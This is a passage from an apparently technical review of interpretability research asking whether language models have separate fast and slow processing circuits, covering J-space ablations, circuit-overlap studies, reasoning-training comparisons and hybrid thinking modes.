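The main evidence for two kinds of processing comes from tasks that used the same information. Changing "Spanish" to "French" altered some answers but not others, although the model, the passage and the underlying fact were the same. Differences in difficulty can't easily explain this, because the model did well on all the tasks before the swap. A single graded system could still produce this pattern if tasks depended on the J-space to different degrees, and the experiments included few tasks that might fall in the middle.

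These results give less support to two separate circuits. Everything passes through the same residual stream, and the J-space is a set of directions in it, not a set of components. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that processing outside the J-space consists of self-contained modules. The closest they come to testing components is an experiment in which they disabled the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that most strongly and faithfully pass J-space content between tokens. This reduced the share of trials in which the model reported a concept the researchers had injected into its activations from 54% to 9%, but changed its most likely next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. Disabling random heads changed the most likely token at 2% of positions and didn't reduce the reports.

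Those heads seem specialised for moving intermediate results, but the 1% is only a cut-off on a ranking, like the 4% of heads that ThinkEdit changes. The experiment also measured reports rather than multi-step reasoning, so it doesn't show that slow processing depends on those heads.

The milder effects of light and medium ablation are consistent with both a single graded system and separate fast and slow circuits. These ablations cover fewer layers and leave more of the mechanism intact, so performance would decline gradually in either case.

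Many swaps failed. In one experiment, the researchers applied the same swap to sixteen kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in 76, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none.

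The failures mostly occurred where the original concept was only weakly present. This may be partly because the swap makes a smaller change when there is less to exchange. The model may also handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the J-lens misses. If every task could read from one shared store, swaps should work for months as well as for countries, so these results support a partly shared format more than a universal one.

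Anthropic published outside researchers' responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One response, by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. The replication matters because outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations. Anthropic has also released code for the J-lens.

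The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, call the work a landmark in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They discussed the paper with one of its authors while it was being revised, and some of its experiments respond to their questions. In the first draft of their commentary, they objected that the paper had not shown ignition. After seeing the results on ambiguous inputs and competing tasks, they accepted that the store seems to have limited capacity, but thought it unclear whether its limits resemble people's.

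Dehaene and Naccache also point to a difference in anatomy. Their theory predicts that workspace neurons have a distinct shape and distribution in the brain, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model. They consider this difference unimportant for whether a machine can have a workspace, but it is central to the question of separate circuits, because an experimenter can't remove units that carry only J-space content if there are none.

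They mention recurrence as another difference, since brain activity can circulate and sustain itself. Gurnee and colleagues reply that successive layers can partly substitute for repeated cycles, and that written tokens let the model continue for longer. On that view, as in the reuse account, the J-space and the chain of thought are two places to keep intermediate results.

The word "automatic" causes a more basic problem, because the researchers suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. That definition would make the claim that automatic tasks survive without the J-space true whatever the experiments find. They also acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need it. To avoid this circularity, someone would have to classify the tasks by another measure, such as how often similar examples appear in the training data, before running the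 ablation. It would be even better to train a small model on a task until it was well practised and measure whether its dependence on the J-space fell. If it did, "automatic" would mean more than "doesn't depend on the J-space."

Of the four accounts, reuse fits these experiments best. Damaging the store of intermediate results mostly harmed slow tasks and spared fast ones, apart from the difficulty with trivia and free answers. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test the account's other prediction, that damaging fast processing harms slow tasks too. One test would be to disable whatever lets the model recall that a spider has eight legs when the prompt names the spider, and then ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has. If the reuse account is right, the J-lens should still show "spider", but the model should no longer be able to give the number of legs.

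## Tracing circuits: parallel routes and shared components

Suppressing the J-space changes the information passed between a model's components, but it doesn't identify which components produce or use it. Researchers use circuit analysis to try to map these components, so they can compare the circuits for fast and slow tasks. "Fast" here means answering by a short internal route, except in the work on thinking modes, where it means answering with thinking switched off.

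### Finding a circuit

Circuit analysis treats a transformer as a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, plus the input and the output. The residual stream provides an edge from each component to every later one. A circuit is a small subset of these edges, generally no more than 5% of the model, according to Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* One of their tasks is making a verb agree with its subject, and activation patching would find the relevant components as follows:

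1. Choose a clean prompt and a corrupted one that needs a different answer. "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are", and "The key on the cabinet" to "is".
2. Define a score, here m = p(plural verbs) − p(singular verbs).
3. Run the model on both prompts and save what every component outputs.
4. Run the clean prompt again with one component's output replaced by its output from the corrupted prompt, and record how far m falls.

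Step 4 takes a separate run for each component or edge, which is slow in a large model. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once:

estimated effect = (z′ − z) · (slope of m with respect to the receiving component's input),

where z is the sending component's output on the clean prompt and z′ its output on the corrupted one. If a one-number output falls from 3 to 1, and m rises by 0.2 for each unit of input, the estimated effect is −0.4. The estimate fails when the slope changes along the way. For example, m may be so close to its maximum on the clean prompt that the slope there is almost zero, which makes an important edge look useless. A variant called EAP-IG therefore averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

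Researchers then keep the edges with the largest estimated effects until the circuit can do most of the task alone. To test this, they run the clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value, and calculate

faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m when fully corrupted) / (m of the intact model − m when fully corrupted).

If the intact model scores 0.8, the fully corrupted model −0.8 and the circuit 0.56, faithfulness is 1.36/1.6, or 85%, the threshold Hanna and colleagues used.

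### Measuring the overlap of two circuits

Suppose the circuit for a fast task has 40 edges, the circuit for a slow task has 100, and they share 30. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit. Here it is 30/110, or 0.27, and the maximum for circuits of these sizes is 0.4. Recall, the share of the fast circuit's edges that are also in the slow one, is 75%. Recall matters more for testing the reuse account, which predicts that a slow circuit should contain most of a fast one. Chance explains very little of this overlap, since two random circuits of these sizes in a model with 10,000 edges would share less than one edge on average.

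Both measures treat all edges as equally important. If the ten edges missing from the slow circuit include the one that retrieves the needed fact, the slow circuit can't do the fast task, even though it contains most of the fast circuit's edges. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measure cross-task faithfulness, which is how well the circuit for one task performs another task when used alone.

### Two routes to one sum

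Attention heads and MLP blocks each do many jobs, so circuits made of them can be hard to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs, whose nodes are features. They replaced the MLP neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million trained features, which often stand for recognisable concepts. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns and added error terms to correct for the remaining differences. They then traced how the features affected one another and the answer, removed weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting graph describes the replacement model, so they checked it by suppressing or activating the same features in the original.

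When the model completed "36+59=", the graph contained two routes. One worked with approximate sizes. Features for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. The other route used only last digits. A feature for numbers ending in 9 led to one for adding a 6 and a 9, and then to one for sums ending in 5. Together the routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

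The two routes do not correspond to fast intuition and slow calculation, because both finish within the same forward pass, both use memorised look-ups, and neither corrects the other. Disabling each route in turn might produce a double dissociation between estimating a sum and giving its last digit, but that would only show that the routes handle different parts of arithmetic.

The model also uses the look-up feature for adding 6 and 9 in other tasks. The feature was active when the model completed a citation for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

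In another example relevant to the reuse account, the model completed "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards saying 9 and, because the context showed that there was more to do, also triggered features that used 9 as an intermediate result. The same look-up can therefore give the final answer to an easy problem and a step in a harder one. Lindsey and colleagues call this graph suggestive of a general strategy, and a single prompt can support little more than that. Reuse of the look-up may also help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, seemed to do the first addition in a longer sum outside the J-space.

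Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. They classified neurons by the results each one promotes, such as results in a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits. One neuron in layer 30 belonged to both classes. A neuron that promotes results in the nineties and one that promotes results ending in 5 would together promote 95, though neither could produce it alone. The many-mechanisms account therefore has good support for arithmetic, but a study of arithmetic alone can't test the account's further claim that these mechanisms don't sort into fast and slow ones.

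### A shortcut beside a two-step route

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" comes closer to a contrast between fast and slow. A model could answer in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or it could use a memorised link directly from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote Austin.

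Interventions in the original model supported the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for saying a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. When the features for saying a capital were suppressed, the model continued with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. Some replacements that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

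By the definitions used here, the shortcut is fast and the route through Texas is slow, even though both finish in the same pass. The two routes also seem able to compete. Dallas was still in the prompt during the California swap, so the shortcut presumably kept promoting Austin, but the longer route determined the answer. Such competition is closer to Sloman's account of competing processes than to Evans and Stanovich's account.

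But finding two routes to one fact does not show that the model has two systems. Both routes here begin with Dallas and end with features that promote Austin, and only the longer one uses knowledge about Texas. If the model had separate fast and slow circuits, this shortcut should share components with shortcuts to unrelated facts, and the Texas step should share components with steps in unrelated problems. Each attribution graph covers a single prompt, so comparing shortcuts would take many graphs. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as existence proofs.

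### Attention heads that appear during reasoning training

If slow processing has its own circuits, training a model to reason might create them. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used EAP-IG to compare circuits before and after such training, mostly in small Qwen models. They called an attention head emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's.

In models that learned by imitating written solutions, many new heads emerged and most of them stayed. These models include the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which developers trained on a stronger model's reasoning (distillation). About two-thirds of the original circuit's heads and all of its MLP blocks remained in the circuit after distillation, so the new heads mostly extended the original circuit. The researchers also trained a model of this kind themselves, and about half of its new heads had emerged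 by the hundredth training step.

By contrast, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, activated only a few heads at a time, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search through components the model already had. In a small Llama model, however, reinforcement learning added many heads late in training, so the contrast may depend on how good the model was at mathematics to begin with.

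To see whether the new heads mattered, they disabled five to ten of them at a time in two distilled models. They did the same with heads found only in the original model's circuit and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three mathematics competitions.

| Heads disabled | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | 7B: AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
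| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| Original model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Removing heads involved in recall reduced the smaller model's score to zero on every test, more likely because the model could no longer write usable text than because its mathematics reuses those heads. In the larger model, removing the TriviaQA heads did little harm, and removing any of the three sets raised the AIME 2024 score. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is a single problem. Disabling about ten emergent heads in the model the researchers trained on written solutions sharply lowered its scores, often to near zero, but this could also be general damage. The ablations therefore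 don't establish that the emergent heads are dedicated to reasoning.

### The same model with thinking on and off

*Thinking Sparks!* includes a comparison of Qwen3-8B's circuits with its thinking mode on and off. The two circuits largely overlapped. Park and colleagues found no heads that belonged only to the thinking circuit, but turning thinking off brought in many additional heads. They suggest that the model uses these heads to compensate for the missing reasoning.

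They then disabled some of the heads that appeared only with thinking off, or halved their output.

| Setting | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA (science) | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking on | 80.0 | 73.3 | 89.1 | 63.1 | 93.8 |
| Thinking off | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 81.4 |
| Thinking off, extra heads disabled | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 83.6 |
| Thinking off, extra heads halved | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 81.8 |

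Disabling the extra heads improved four of the five scores, although the gain on each AIME test was only two problems. When the model could make up to 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the intact version did slightly better than the altered versions. The extra heads may therefore make the attempts more varied, which lowers the score when the model gets only one attempt.

This result is the most direct circuit evidence against separate circuits for the two modes. Both modes use the same weights, so the result can't come from a difference in training. If the circuits were separate, some heads should work only when the model thinks, but the search found none. Even under the reuse account, which allows for some machinery that only slow processing needs, we would expect a few.

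The extra heads in the fast mode are less of a problem for the reuse account than they first appear. A model that can't spread its work over thousands of tokens may have to do more in each forward pass, which could require more heads. But a model can still write out some reasoning in its answer when thinking is switched off, so the comparison may be between long and short written reasoning.

The way Park and colleagues built their circuits leaves a larger gap. Their prompts contained a problem followed by the opening words of a response, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for a reasoning model and "To determine" for an ordinary one. A circuit found this way explains how the model begins. The analysis could easily miss a head that checks a calculation 3,000 tokens later, because there was no calculation to check at that point. They also disabled only the extra heads, so their test doesn't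 show whether disabling the shared heads would harm both modes. And the result comes from one model, whose developers trained both modes into the same weights, where behavior from one mode can appear in the other.

### Circuits for unrelated tasks also overlap

Two circuits can overlap a great deal even if the tasks have little in common. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying who receives an object in a sentence, a multiple-choice task about colours, and easy and hard school science questions. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, made up of the top 10% of components. The task's circuit was every component that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

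They then asked whether the circuits were consistent (the same parts recur across examples of a task) and specific (disabling a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task more than disabling another task's circuit). The table gives their EAP-IG results for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks and for circuits made of single neurons.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
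| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from disabling a task's own circuit instead of another's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

At the level of heads and blocks, the addition circuit was about as important for science questions as the science-question circuit itself. The average intersection over union (IoU) between two tasks' circuits was 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two picked out relevant words whatever the task.

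This weakens the inference from the overlap in Qwen3-8B. Park and colleagues used the same method on the same kinds of component, so their two circuits might have overlapped heavily even if the modes had as little in common as addition and science questions. They would need to compare the overlap between modes with the overlap between unrelated tasks in the same model. The absence of heads exclusive to thinking is more informative, because circuits that overlap heavily can still have exclusive components. The addition circuit had some, and disabling the components that were in it but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

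The neuron circuits were specific, but they showed no sign of the few large groups that would suggest two systems. Circuits for different tasks overlapped very little, except those for the two sets of science questions. That fits the many-mechanisms account, but it may also reflect how rarely the same neurons recur even within one task. Sparse autoencoder features, which should be easier to interpret than neurons, gave similar results in the one model that Li and Subramani tested.

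### Looking for a network instead of a circuit

None of these comparisons tests for a general fast system or a general slow one. Hanna and colleagues designed such a test for a different division, between formal and functional language skills. Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a language network that handles grammar and word meaning but not reasoning or knowledge of the world. To look for a counterpart in language models, Hanna and colleagues chose five formal tasks, such as verb agreement and pluralizing an invented word, and five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital and keeping track of which box contains an apple. They found circuits for all ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters.

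If formal and functional circuits are dissociated, formal circuits should differ from functional ones and also resemble one another. If we required only the difference, ten unrelated circuits would count as two networks.

| Pair of tasks | Median IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which circuit does which task |

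Formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with each other than with functional ones, so by this measure there was hardly any formal network. The clearest groups were narrower. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an IoU of 0.43, and those for three tasks about tracking people or objects averaged 0.27. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, and the connections between these blocks made up most of what the circuits shared. Removing the shared part at least halved the circuits' size but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10.

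Cross-task faithfulness gave more support to a division between formal and functional tasks. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, without using the labels, the formal tasks clustered together, apart from the functional ones. The division was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or neurons. Hanna and colleagues regard this measure as valid because it gives more weight to the edges that matter most. But a typical formal circuit recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, far less than a single network for all formal tasks would. Clustering also arranges any set of tasks into a tree, whether or not there is a real boundary between them.

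The same design would work for comparing fast and slow processing, with perhaps five tasks of each kind. If there are two systems, recalling a birth date should resemble recalling a chemical symbol more than working out someone's age. If mechanisms follow subject matter, recalling a birth date should be more like working out an age, since both involve dates.

Hanna and colleagues' data contain a hint of each pattern. The two capital-city tasks, which require simple recall, formed their own cluster, apart from functional tasks that require using information in the prompt. But the two capital-city tasks are almost the same, so they may have clustered together because both are about geography. Arithmetic and choosing a later year than the one in the prompt both involve reasoning with numbers, but their circuits didn't overlap especially strongly in Llama 3, the only model in which the researchers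 compared them. That would be surprising if slow processing had a single circuit, although both tasks need only a one-token answer and may not be slow.

### Thresholds, methods and directions

Different methods can find quite different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with a second method, relevance patching, and the two methods' circuits for the same task had an IoU of only 0.23. That is less than half the overlap EAP-IG found between different tasks. Their main contrast between components and neurons held with both methods, but an exact figure for the overlap between fast and slow circuits would mean little unless the method were named.

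Which components appear to belong to a circuit also depends on how their effect is measured. *Ghost Heads Across Training* reports patching experiments on OLMo-3-7B with two measures, one based on the model's top answer and the other on its whole probability distribution. The measures agreed on most components, but certain attention heads looked important by the first and had almost no effect by the second. Someone using only the first measure could count these heads as part of a reasoning circuit.

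Cut-offs cause a problem here too, as they did when Zhang and colleagues divided features into thirds. Park and colleagues kept only edges with scores above 0.1. If a head's strongest edge scored 0.101 with thinking off and 0.099 with it on, the head would look exclusive to the fast mode, though its contribution barely changed. Dropping weak connections can have a large effect. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and examined 27 features that seemed to work across languages. Of these, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning.

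Attribution graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed. In the French version of that prompt, an important step worked by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to, which the graph couldn't show. If a thinking mode works partly by redirecting attention to earlier results, a graph could miss the difference between the modes altogether.

Even a component that both modes use equally may do different things in each. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and one head added (2, 0) to it with thinking off and (0, 2) with thinking on. The head would be equally important to both circuits, but its two outputs would be orthogonal, and later components could respond to only one of them. Two modes could therefore be separate in this sense even if they shared every head and MLP block. One way to check is to run the same problem in both modes, find a point where the model is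 about to write the same number, and swap a shared head's outputs between the two runs. If the number stays the same after most swaps, but changes when the head's output comes from a different problem, the head is probably doing the same job in both modes.

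## Comparing training methods and built-in separation

Park and colleagues found that training a model to reason can bring new attention heads into its circuit, but did not show that those heads are dedicated to reasoning. Other researchers have compared models before and after such training and tried to rebuild the difference from simpler parts. Developers can also try to separate the fast and slow modes deliberately, through training or by giving each mode its own components. "Fast" here means answering with little or no written reasoning, except in the puzzle-solving networks, where it describes how often a module updates.

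### Steering a base model into reasoning

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training adds new ways of reasoning or teaches a model when to use the ones it has. The final version, for ICML 2026, covers nine pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a thinking model trained from it. Developers trained four of the thinking models by reinforcement learning, four by distillation, and one, QwQ-32B, by imitation of written reasoning followed by reinforcement learning.

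The researchers tried to rebuild each thinking model from its base model in three steps:

1. **List the behaviours.** They averaged the thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages. Another language model named each feature after reading example sentences. One was "Applying Known Formulas". The final lists had 5 to 15 behaviours.
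2. **Find a vector for each behaviour.** They ran the thinking model's text through the base model and found the tokens where the two models would have chosen differently. For each behaviour, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to choose the thinking model's token at those points. A small network set the strength.
3. **Time the vectors.** They let the base model write a solution while the thinking model ran alongside. If both models favoured the same next token, the base model wrote it. If they disagreed, a classifier read the thinking model's activations, picked a behaviour, and added its vector to the base model's activations.

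They measured how much of the gap between the two models this hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy).

On MATH500, for example, the largest base model in the reinforcement-learning group scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the thinking model 95.8%. The hybrid therefore recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 points between the base and thinking models, or about 60%. The table gives this percentage for every pair on three mathematics tests.

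| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
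| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning recover about 76% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distilled models, but the four distilled pairs in their table average about 8%, and the average reaches 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. The October 2025 version of the paper, which covered four thinking models, reported recovering up to 91% of the gap and applied the first conclusion to thinking models in general. The newer results no longer support that general claim.

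The gains seem to depend on the specific behaviours and vectors used for steering. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Picking behaviours at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model worse. The hybrid steered only about 5–12% of tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs. A choice among 15 behaviours carries at most about 4 bits (log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9), so the thinking model can't simply have passed the solution to the base model this way.

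The hybrids recovered 76% of the gap on average, but on the two harder tests, where reasoning matters most, they recovered only about half of it for the 7B and 32B models. The smallest model's recovery was near 100% on those tests, but its gap was less than 10 points.

The hybrid also relied on a complete thinking model to time its interventions. At every token, it compared the base model's choice with the thinking model's and intervened wherever they differed. Detecting when a step needs checking may take a lot of machinery, and the thinking model supplied all of it here. The experiment therefore supports the reuse account for the individual steps of reasoning but leaves open how much new machinery controls them. Sotala's version of the account allows for some new machinery, such as rules for choosing the next step. A stricter test would train a small classifier to decide when to apply the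 vectors based on the base model's activations, with the thinking model switched off.

The list of behaviours may be less reliable than it looks. The researchers retrained one autoencoder from different random starting points, and on average 93% of its features matched between runs. They counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.7. But they also report that the feature directions within an autoencoder had cosine similarities near 1 with each other. If that was true of this autoencoder, almost any two features would have matched.

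Several things could explain the unrecovered part. Training may have added new mechanisms, or changed existing ones in ways that a single vector at one layer can't reproduce. Fifteen categories may also be too coarse. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could be partly due to their own difficulty finding good vectors.

### What distillation changes inside a model

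Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was trained from. They first replaced the distilled model's MLP blocks with the original model's and kept everything else, including the distilled model's attention heads. The resulting model showed little sign of long reasoning, with responses that averaged about 1,200 tokens and almost never contained "wait". The changes to the attention heads were therefore not enough on their own to produce long reasoning.

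They then placed an adapter beside each original MLP block and trained it to supply what was missing:

original MLP(x) + adapter(x) ≈ distilled MLP(x).

Each adapter has 8,192 features, and at most about ten are active at a typical token. With the adapters, the model's responses were as long as the distilled model's, and it typically regained 50–90% of the accuracy that distillation had added.

A language model sorted 7,000 of these features by the text that activated them. It classed about 48% as ordinary language features, 37% as features for technical subjects such as mathematics and code, and only 8.6% as specific to reasoning. If distillation mainly built a circuit for reasoning, most of the features should concern reasoning. This is a rough measure, as Hu and colleagues say, because a feature that is active on algebra could well carry out a step of an argument.

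The features behind "wait" and similar words were easier to trace. The researchers found 4,812 features that promote such words and 811 that respond to formatting at fixed places in the prompt. Adding both groups to the model with the original MLP blocks raised its use of "wait" from almost nothing to 8.2 times per 1,000 tokens. Adding only the first group resulted in 1.5 uses per 1,000 tokens, and adding only the second resulted in 0.2.

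In one case, the model correctly reached the answer 70 and then wrote "Wait". The attribution graph showed no meaningful influence from the 70 on "Wait" and no adapter features that checked the answer. Distillation seems to have added a small, dedicated mechanism that makes the model hesitate whether or not it has found an error. Hesitating may still help on hard problems by giving the model another attempt. On AIME 2025, removing the features that produce this hesitation lowered accuracy from 26% to 20%.

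These results suggest another explanation for the low recovery in distilled models. Much of the improvement may come from thousands of small changes in how a model handles technical material, which fifteen vectors could hardly reproduce. That would fit the many-mechanisms account better than the idea of a separate slow circuit. But the two groups studied different pairs of models, so the explanation needs testing on the same pair.

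New machinery alone would also not show that the circuits are separate, because the model might use it for quick answers too. Neither group tested whether it does. An experimenter could disable the adapter features that matter most for long reasoning and see whether the model's one-word answers get worse.

### Training one set of weights for two modes

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually train a model to switch its thinking mode on and off. They add a control token to each training prompt and pair the prompt with either a long reasoned answer or a short direct one. Both kinds of example adjust the same weights, so nothing in the design requires the two modes to be separate.

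Behavior from the slow mode often appears in quick-mode answers, an effect Wang and colleagues call leakage. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on problems from AIME 2024, compared with 11,395 with thinking on. Some of the answers written with thinking off contained remarks such as "Wait — this is not correct". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode, averaged 1,729 tokens and never used such words.

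A language model judge found reasoning in 92–100% of the answers three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the judge counted any step-by-step work in the visible answer, and the paper's example prompt asks the model to reason step by step. Reflective words such as "wait" and "hmm" were much rarer. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B used them less than 1% as often with thinking off as with it on.

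A more controlled comparison used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on 80,000 examples. One learned only to think, one learned only to give short answers, and one learned both modes. On MATH500 with thinking on, the version that learned both modes did about as well as the thinking-only version (86.1% and 86.7%). With thinking off, it was more accurate than the short-answer version (77.4% against 53.1%), presumably because it was still reasoning. Its answers averaged 2,971 tokens instead of 430, and used reflective words about 60% as often as when thinking was on. On AIME 2024, however, this reasoning with thinking off almost disappeared. Answers averaged 854 tokens, and only one reflective word appeared in all of them.

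More training data, a larger share of short answers, and taking the long and short answers from different questions all reduced leakage. With 20,000 examples, first teaching the model to reason and then mixing in short answers also shortened its quick answers on MATH500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. The researchers suggest that long reasoning examples dominate the weight updates when the two kinds are mixed from the start, but they haven't tested this.

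If both modes ran on the same machinery and differed only in how the model used it, one would expect leakage. But a model with separate circuits and an unreliable switch would also leak, so the text alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

The quick mode can also interfere with the slow one. Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026), in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on 1,500 long solutions to Olympiad-level problems and between 375 and 6,000 short solutions to school problems. They tried seven ratios of long to short solutions and three schedules (long solutions first, short solutions first, or the two interleaved).

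Averaged over the schedules, the model's accuracy on hard problems in thinking mode fell from 22.4% with the fewest short solutions to 19.9% with the most. Its accuracy on easy problems with thinking off rose only from 68.5% to 70.1%. Across all settings, higher accuracy in one mode tended to go with lower accuracy in the other (r = −0.58). Interleaving had the best or joint-best average in both modes, although the best schedule depended on the ratio.

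The trade-off is consistent with a shared system in which the two kinds of training change the same weights in conflicting ways. But the differences are small, since 2.5 points on the 375 hard test problems is only about nine problems. The short solutions were also all for easy questions, so training on more of them could have made the model worse at hard mathematics regardless of mode. Its responses in thinking mode also became shorter, from about 7,000 to 5,700 on the paper's measure of length, so it may just have been doing less of the same processing.

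### Separate MLP blocks for each mode

After their leakage study, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proposed a design that builds the separation into the network. In *Path-Lock Expert*, every layer has two MLP blocks, one for each mode. The last control token in the prompt determines which block every layer uses for the whole response. The two modes share everything else, including the attention heads.

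The two blocks start as copies of the original model's MLP block. Each training example then adjusts the shared parts and only one of the blocks, which is the thinking block for thinking examples and the other block for direct answers. The model has about 1.67 times as many parameters as the original but does the same amount of computation per token, because only one block runs.

The table compares this design with ordinary training on both modes, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. All the figures are with thinking off.

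| Test | Accuracy: one block | Two blocks | Tokens: one block | Two blocks | Reflective words per answer: one block | Two blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 35.3% | 44.7% | 8,665 | 4,101 | 6.01 | 0.35 |
| MATH500 | 83.3% | 82.4% | 1,040 | 702 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 46.0% | 45.9% | 2,514 | 736 | 5.34 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-STEM | 86.7% | 86.6% | 264 | 180 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

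Separate blocks shortened the answers and removed most of the reflective words on all four tests, but improved accuracy on only one. In thinking mode, accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed about the same (61.3% with two blocks and 60.0% with one). In the mode that is supposed to respond directly, 4,101 tokens is still a long answer.

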